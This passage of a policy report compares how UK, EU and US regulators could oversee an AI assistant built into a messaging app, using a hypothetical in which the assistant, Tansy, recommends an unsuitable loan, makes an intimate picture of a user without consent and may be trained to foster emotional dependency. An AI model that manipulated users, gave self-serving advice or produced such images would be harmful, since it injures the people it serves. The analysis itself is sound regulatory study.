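Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, argued for a dedicated regulator by comparing AI with medicines. She said the drug industry is a big business that does enormous good and can do a lot of damage, and no developed country would leave it to privacy and human rights regulators. When she asked whether the witnesses could refuse approval to a new AI product, the Equality and Human Rights Commission said it could not. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but the ICO has no veto.

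Holmes argues that many regulators, each with little experience of AI, "look like no competent regulator at all". The Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise found, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that the resulting gaps leave people harmed by AI without redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for one regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

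In the holiday chat, a single investigator could see that one model gave the poor advice and made the picture, and could order Tansy's maker to fix it in every app that uses it. Priya would have one place to complain. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's plan, which would require approval before anyone could offer systems with a high risk of harming human rights. Each company in the supply chain would also have its own duty of due diligence, which would suit merged products because it would bind Tansy's maker as well as the messaging company. The committee complained that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their models.

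A single AI regulator would still have a perimeter, set by the definition of AI. In Goodhart's terms, the line between AI and ordinary software would separate close substitutes. Suppose Dan had used a price-comparison website that ranks loans with a simple formula and takes the same commission. He could end up with the same unsuitable loan, but the AI regulator would have no role. The FCA would still need to regulate the lender, the website and any human broker, so the two regulators would have to agree on who handles which complaint.

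Expertise is the other difficulty. Specialists in language models are scarce, so it makes sense to put them in one place. But they would also need to know about consumer credit, medical devices and child protection, or regularly consult the regulators who do. The comparison with medicines is weaker here too, because a medicines regulator judges a product against the condition it treats, while Tansy has no single use to test.

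Creating a regulator also takes time. Ofcom already existed when Parliament put it in charge of enforcing the Online Safety Act, and it still spent a year and a half writing codes of practice.

One compromise is to keep the sector regulators and put a central body above them. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a statutory body that would convene the regulators, possibly by leading the DRCF, and make sure they give AI priority and have the money for it. Breeze was open to a coordinating body as long as it delegated matters within Ofcom's expertise, and thought it could help decide, for example, whether a product is a companion chatbot or a therapy chatbot. The arrangement would work only if the central body could settle disputes, for example by ordering one regulator to take a case, which the DRCF cannot do.

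### The authority that supervises the host service

A third approach gives jurisdiction over a new capability to the regulator that already supervises the product it joins. For the holiday chat, that is Ofcom. Ofcom already has the messaging company's risk assessments, can demand more documents and knows whom to contact there. It can also assess Tansy together with the rest of the app. The picture did harm partly because Tansy could use profile photographs and post to a group, and an expert on the model alone might miss that.

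This approach needs the least new law and covers a feature from its first day, as the Digital Services Act did with Google's AI Overviews.

Assigning jurisdiction by host product works poorly for the loan, because Ofcom has no particular knowledge of debt and Parliament gave it no power over credit. If a bank built Tansy into its app, the FCA could easily supervise the advice but would be a poor judge of the picture. Tansy's regulator would also change with every new host, and a standalone Tansy would have no regulator. A company could even choose its regulator by choosing where to launch a feature first.

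### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. This division was awkward when one company made both a model and the chatbot built on it, or when a chatbot was inside a platform that the Commission already supervised under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

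In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would give the AI Office jurisdiction over more of these cases. The European Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert dates that vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's adoption to 29 June. The new powers applied from 2 August.

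Under the European Union's final text, the AI Office alone supervises Tansy's maker and other companies whose model and system come from one corporate group. It also has exclusive competence over systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission's proposal required the same provider to develop both model and system, and that the wider corporate-group test matches what the Council asked for in March. Under the wider test, a company cannot change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

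The rule on corporate groups has exceptions where specialist supervision exists, such as for products covered by EU safety law, critical infrastructure and some systems that financial institutions provide. The text has no such exceptions for systems built into very large platforms. A national financial supervisor would normally oversee a bank's credit-scoring tool, but read literally, the text could give that role to the AI Office if a very large platform built the tool in. The bank could cite a recital saying sector supervisors should remain responsible in certain cases.

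The AI Office has jurisdiction over the company that provides a system. It has jurisdiction over a deployer, meaning a company that uses the system, only if the deployer is the provider itself or belongs to the same group. In the holiday chat, Tansy's maker developed both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office would supervise the maker, while a national authority would supervise the messaging company. If the messaging company bought Tansy's maker, the AI Office would supervise both.

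If the company instead took only the model and built its own assistant around it, jurisdiction would depend on the app's regulatory status. WhatsApp's designation as a very large platform, for example, covers public channels but not private groups, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers an assistant in a private group.

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the rules for them will not apply until December 2027, and recommending a lender may not count as assessing creditworthiness. So Dan would depend on consumer credit law and the national supervisor that enforces it.

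The picture could come under the ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. The ban covers a general assistant only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. One accident might not meet that standard, so investigators would have to test whether Tansy did it repeatedly. The ban on using such systems does not cover accidental images, so the messaging company would probably not be in breach, and the national authority would have little to pursue.

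A national authority that suspects Tansy's maker of a violation must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. It can also start a case by itself or after a complaint, but a national regulator that receives the first complaints can do little beyond sending a request.

For assistants inside very large platforms, the Commission starts with the platform's DSA risk assessment, and the officials who read it may ask the AI Office for an opinion. Officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the DSA team obtained internal tests showing that Tansy often undressed people in pictures and the company didn't agree to their reuse, the AI Office would have to request the tests again under its own powers, even though both teams work for the Commission.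 The rule protects companies from handing over documents for one purpose and being fined for another, but it reduces the advantage of having one institution in charge.

Regulators' capacity may matter more than any of these rules. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities both began enforcement on 2 August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days earlier. Legislators added a requirement that the Commission give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget process.

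### Emotional dependency in the EU

By late 2026 the Commission enforced the AI Act's rules on models, many of its rules on chatbots, and the DSA's duties on very large services. That made it fairly close to a single regulator, at least for the biggest companies. But the complaints that Schaldemose and Leufer made about ChatGPT still apply, because emotional dependency may be covered by neither the DSA nor the AI Act's work on catastrophic risks.

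Suppose Dan comes home from the holiday and starts talking to Tansy for hours every night. The AI Office has jurisdiction over Tansy's maker, but The Next Web reports that the office's first enforcement questions to AI companies concerned their security procedures, which have little to do with a lonely man's dependence on an AI.

The AI Act might help, because it bans systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm by using manipulative techniques or exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. The ban might cover a chatbot trained to discourage people from leaving. It probably would not cover one that is simply pleasant to talk to, and the harm to Dan would be hard to prove.

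The gap therefore comes mostly from the regulators' duties. Moving cases from national authorities to the AI Office put more cases in one place but added no duty to prevent dependency. A new British AI regulator with the same duties as today's regulators would have the same gap.

### A consumer-protection body as backstop

The United States has no general AI law, and much of the work of regulating AI falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its main power is enforcing a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

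The main advantage of this power is that the FTC can use it without first classifying the product. The same test applies to a chatbot, a messaging app or a combination of the two. Redesigning a product to avoid the test is also harder than removing a search function.

The FTC has used its powers over AI companies more widely since its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.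 Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC, a consumer-protection agency, was asking about matters that the EU assigns to a specialist office.

If Dan and Priya lived in Ohio, the FTC could act on a false claim by Tansy that the loan was the cheapest available, or on a hidden commission. An honest recommendation of a bad loan would be harder to challenge. The FTC has treated posting intimate pictures without consent as unfair to the people in them, so it could take up Priya's complaint. It also enforces the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

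The FTC's authority as a backstop is also limited. Congress excluded banks from the ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the FTC enforces, so the FTC could pursue the messaging company but not a bank that made the loan. The agency also mostly acts after people have suffered harm. It cannot require a risk assessment before a launch, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban. Because the ban is so broad, much of the enforcement depends on what the agency's current leaders think is worth pursuing.

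In Britain, the CMA could play this part. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. It could use that power against a hidden commission on Dan's loan even if the FCA concluded that the app was outside its perimeter.

### How the models compare

| | Coordinating regulators | One AI regulator | The host's supervisor | Consumer-protection body |
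|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the holiday chat | Loan and picture, with gaps where nobody has the power | Loan and picture, so long as AI was involved | Picture; the loan only with new powers | Loan and picture, if the company deceived or unfairly injured someone |
| Expertise | Strong on lending and data, uneven on AI models | Strong on models, weaker on lending | Strong on the app | General |
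| Speed | Can start now, but slow where a remit is in doubt | Slow to set up, then able to act before launch | Can start now, sometimes before launch | Can start now, usually after the harm |
| Duplication | Up to four investigations | Less, though the FCA still supervises lenders | Little for the picture | Overlaps with most other regulators |
| Accountability | Hard to say who failed | Clear | Clear until Tansy moves to another host | Clear, but priorities change with the leadership |

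A government can give more than one regulator jurisdiction over a new capability. The EU combines the host's supervisor, a specialist office and national authorities, and Britain could add a stronger backstop to its sector regulators without much new law. Any combination needs a rule about which regulator acts first. Otherwise, Priya could send the same complaint to four offices, and each could tell her that another was better placed to handle it.

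The EU has such a rule for very large platforms, in the DSA risk assessment, and a deadline for answering national authorities. The DRCF could agree on something similar informally. Ofcom might open the case on any assistant inside a messaging app, pass the loan question to the FCA, and publish a notice if no regulator had power over part of the case. A deadline of two or three weeks would suit this better than four months. However, an informal agreement would not bind a regulator that was short of money, and the regulator that received the first complaint might have good reason to keep a popular case or hand an expensive one to another regulator.

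### Britain's argument over an AI bill

The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and two parliamentary committees had called for action in quite different terms.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a law covering AI of every kind, from software that guesses people's emotions to superintelligence. Parliament would set broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice that regulators can update. Simple tools for shopping or planning social events would have light duties, and high-risk systems would have heavier ones. The government would ban emotional inference and the development of systems so powerful that they might escape human control. A holiday planner like Tansy would have light duties until it started recommending loans. The regulator would then have to decide whether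 to judge it by its usual work or by the riskiest thing it does.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) focused on the most advanced models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them, relies on companies' cooperation because it has no legal right to see a model before release and cannot block its release. The committee stressed that the institute is "not a regulator". The MPs listed ten gaps, including the absence of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment. They recommended a combination of approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

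The MPs on the business committee want someone to have power over the model before it reaches any product. The human rights committee also wants someone to be accountable for what the product does to Priya. A bill could grant that power over the model without changing who is accountable for the product's effects. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

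The government had two months to answer the human rights committee, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says it made no commitments by the deadline. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common standards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated law.

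The main argument for waiting is that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 7 December (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The argument has some merit, because American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, and Apple and Meta both held products back from the EU. A rule that developers must hand over unreleased models for testing might lead some of them not to release those models in Britain.

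The argument is much weaker for assistants inside products that Britons already use. Apple and Meta eventually launched their AI features in the EU, and a messaging company with millions of British users would lose more by leaving the UK than by stopping Tansy from making fake nude pictures of them. Parliament could settle which regulator takes the lead on such an assistant without passing a law on frontier models. Under section 216A, ministers could give Ofcom power over illegal AI pictures in 2027, before any AI bill. That power would not cover an unsuitable loan, so Dan's protection would still depend on the FCA's perimeter.
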